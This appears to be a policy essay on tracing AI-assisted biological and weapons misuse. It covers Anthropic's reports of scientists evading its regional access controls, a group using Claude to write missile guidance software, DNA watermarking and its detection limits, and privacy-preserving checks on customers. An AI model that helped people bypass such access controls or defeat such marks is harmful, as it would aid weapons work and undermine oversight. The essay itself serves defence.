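| Redesigned toxins | Mostly allowed the work | New medicines |

The users had bypassed controls that block access from certain regions, and some had obscured the purpose of their research. Anthropic nevertheless describes them as "working scientists" and says, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could endanger them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic also withheld the names because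 it was uncertain about the scientists' aims.

The company had grounds for suspicion besides the biology. In every case, it suspected links to a government or military in a banned country, deliberate concealment of identity and location, or both, according to an NBC News report that Common Dreams quotes. These are reasons to investigate, but a scientist might hide their location simply to use a tool that is unavailable at home.

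In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. Anthropic does not present the five cases as evidence of an imminent attack. They are good evidence that people were getting past its access controls, but much weaker evidence of what the scientists intended. Outsiders cannot check either conclusion against the original conversations, so in these cases it is fair to complain, as a social media user quoted in The National (2026) did, that the company makes claims nobody can verify.

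Anthropic could act without establishing intent. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules, which was much easier to show. But bans had limited effect. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the service the scientists used was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the research output.

The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That is roughly to be expected when misuse is rare, and it means that a search for a few worrying projects also exposes many harmless ones.

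### One identity for each user and a history for each file

Linking accounts would take much less guesswork if each user had a common identity across platforms. The American Science Cloud's planned login system would provide one for federal facilities, but not for a commercial assistant or a DNA supplier. It would also make a stolen login more useful, so the operator would need a quick way to suspend an account everywhere at once.

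Files also need provenance records, which show where a dataset or design came from, who changed it and which version of a model they used. The usual method relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one letter of a DNA sequence produces a completely different hash. If each system records the hash of each file it receives and passes on, an investigator can trace an enzyme from the training data through the model to the supplier's order.

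Programmers have used hashes for decades, but getting six organisations to record the same information is much harder. A hash can also reveal that a file has changed, but not what the original contained. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran into this problem in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*. A document describing part of their method did not match the hash stored with the results, and they could not recover the original. They confirmed eight of its nine settings from other records and had to rely on the software's default for the last. Organisations therefore need to keep the files as well as their hashes.

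### Comparing customers without exchanging lists

Two DNA suppliers may each have an unresolved concern about the same customer without knowing it. They could find out by exchanging lists of the customers they are concerned about, but that would expose everyone else on the lists. Privacy-preserving matching lets them find only the names they have in common.

In one version, each supplier converts a customer's identifier into a number and raises it to a secret power. Suppose the number is 3, the first supplier's secret power is 2, and the second supplier's is 5.

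- The first supplier sends 3² = 9, and the second calculates 9⁵ = 59,049.
- The second supplier sends 3⁵ = 243, and the first calculates 243² = 59,049.

The results match because the order of the two powers makes no difference, so both suppliers learn that they share this customer. A different customer would produce a different result. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so real systems use enormous ones and a form of arithmetic that makes doing so impractical.

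The mathematics is well established, and SecureDNA already uses related cryptography to compare orders with a list of hazards. Matching customers between suppliers is a further step. It would partly address Kevin Esvelt's concern about customers who use several suppliers, but it is not among the duties NTI lists under the November 2026 policy.

Unless both suppliers verify the same underlying identity, the method will miss someone who gives a university address to one and a private address to the other. Using two suppliers is normal, so suppliers should compare only customers with unresolved flags. After a match, a person still has to read both files, which the suppliers need legal permission to share.

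### Marks in AI-designed sequences

Someone can copy a DNA sequence without its provenance record, but copying the sequence also copies any mark inside it, often called a watermark. Provatas and colleagues tested a watermark by adapting SynthID, a method for marking AI-generated text, to two models that generate DNA sequences.

Both models write six letters at a time, so each step is a choice among 4⁶ = 4,096 blocks. A secret key and the previous four blocks determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1, and the software then favours the 1s. If a candidate *x* has probability *p(x)* and mark *g(x)*, its new probability is

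*p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)*,

where *G* is the total probability of all candidates marked 1.

Suppose there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the key marks only the second with a 1. *G* is 0.4, so the second candidate rises to 0.4 × 1.6 = 64% and the first falls to 36%. If the key marked only the first, the first would rise to 84%. If it marked both or neither, the probabilities would stay the same. Across these four combinations, the first candidate's probability averages 60%, its original value, so the method leaves a statistical trace without favouring particular DNA in the long run.

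The software applies 30 sets of marks to each block. Anyone with the key can later recalculate them and count the 1s, which should make up about half the marks in ordinary DNA and more in marked DNA. The AI-written part could begin anywhere and be on either of DNA's two strands, so the detector searches 16,136 overlapping stretches of a 3,456-letter sequence. It reports a mark only if some stretch has a count with less than about a one in 1.6 million chance of occurring in unmarked DNA.

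The detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model. It found nearly all of them after random edits at a rate of 2% per letter, but missed most at 10%. It wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% to 0.2% of ordinary sequences. The team's highest upper estimate for this error rate, which counted sequences in pairs, was 0.85%. The marks made no detectable difference to 14 statistical measures of the DNA, but nobody tested whether the sequences worked in a cell. The team published its keys and did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

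These results are promising for long sequences. Project A's genes are about a third as long as the AI-written DNA in the test, so the detector would have less evidence to count. The shortest stretch it can handle is 384 letters, so it can't be used on the 50-letter pieces that suppliers will have to screen.

At the measured false alarm rate, a supplier that checked a million ordinary orders of the tested length would get between 1,000 and 2,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, and most marked sequences passed by a wide enough margin that they would still be detected. The mark is more useful for checking whether a sequence already under suspicion came from a particular model. The model's operator would then have to search its logs to identify the user.

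Other researchers have worked on marks that survive further steps. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Language of Life*, describe one that carries over from DNA to the protein it encodes. *MARCO* (2026) marks AI-designed protein structures, and the marks carry over to other models trained on those structures, which could help a developer show that someone had copied its work. All of these are still research methods. The absence of a mark proves nothing, because natural DNA and the output of other models have none.

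### Who receives a report

DNA orders have the clearest reporting route. According to NTI, verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will standardise the timelines and procedures. The FBI may therefore become the first organisation to see when several suppliers flag the same customer. How well this works will depend largely on NIST's procedures, because most matches come from legitimate laboratories.

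The route is less developed for the other platforms. Monrad and colleagues are still looking to develop ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement. They consider such reporting an increasingly important complement to refusals and access controls. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, is also starting a programme that will initially cover contract research companies, automated laboratories and physical materials such as live pathogens. In June, the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) called the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. The new screening policy has since improved matters for DNA orders, but it does not connect those orders to the records of AI companies or laboratories.

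Some information is worth sharing even when there is nothing to report to the police. Banks and electricity companies warn one another about computer attacks through industry bodies, often without identifying the victim. A similar body for AI-directed research could circulate descriptions of suspicious patterns and near misses. For now, companies make their own arrangements. Anthropic told other affected AI companies and government authorities about the chikungunya case, but a university that hosts a protein model might not have known whom to ask.

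Until a common system exists, each operator should name a contact for urgent reports and find out in advance which FBI office to call. It should also ask to hear the outcome of each report it makes, because without knowing which were mistaken, it cannot improve its flags or clear the people affected.

### How closely to watch researchers

Anthropic argues that AI companies can see activity that governments cannot, and that early knowledge of risky research leaves time for a policy response or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. Its venom and toxin cases support part of this argument. A filter that judges each request could not tell medicine from weapons work, because the same request might serve either. Anthropic therefore wants to verify users and their institutions and retain enough data to identify misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises a RAND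 strategy that also includes watching for signs of misuse.

Tracing misuse mainly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Conversations with an AI assistant may contain unpublished results, patent ideas and criticism of colleagues. Anthropic writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" of defensive value, which helps investigators but also gives scientists a good reason to use something else. The company also has its own interest in biology. Axios reports that it announced in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. A scientist in the same field could reasonably want a guarantee that misuse investigators will not share customers' work with the company's researchers.

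Public platforms can get much of the security benefit with less intrusion. Routine records of identities, times, file hashes and computing jobs would let investigators make most of the links they need. Software would still have to scan some requests for initial signs of misuse, but a person could open the contents only after a specific flag and with a second person's approval. Except in an emergency, the user should have a chance to explain before losing access.

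The operator should also publish how many flags it raised, how many it cleared and how many cases it referred. Outsiders could then judge whether the monitoring was finding anything, without learning who had been flagged. If nearly all the flags fell on virologists or on scientists from one country and almost none led to a referral, the operator would have a strong reason to change its rules.

### When the model runs on private hardware

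All this depends on some organisation being able to see the activity. Nobody can recall published weights, and a user can run them on a private computer without sending a record to anyone. The mark that Provatas and colleagues tested would not help much either, because it comes from the software that chooses each block of DNA rather than from the weights, and a private user need not run that software.

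Anthropic encountered this limit in its conventional weapons cases. A group in Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. In another case, a researcher in China was using Claude while also running a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic learned about the toolkit and the separate model only because their owners were also using its service.

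Investigators can look for traces before and after the private work. A host may know who downloaded a restricted model, but an open download may leave little more than an internet address. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Axios that open biological tools and data worry her more than proprietary ones, which companies already restrict. For Project B, the later traces might be metal purchases or an export licence application. For biology, a DNA supplier's record may be the only one connecting a person to a design, which strengthens the case for extending record-keeping to private buyers.

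Provatas and colleagues describe a proposal by the biologists David Baker and George Church to store synthetic gene sequences and data about their production in repositories that officials could search only in an emergency. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could look for the organism's genes among past orders without having monitored every customer's work. The repositories would need strong protection because they would hold trade secrets and dangerous sequences. They would have no record of DNA made on an unregistered machine, or of a natural microbe that someone had altered by older methods. In those cases, investigators would have to rely on the organism itself, witnesses and any equipment they found.
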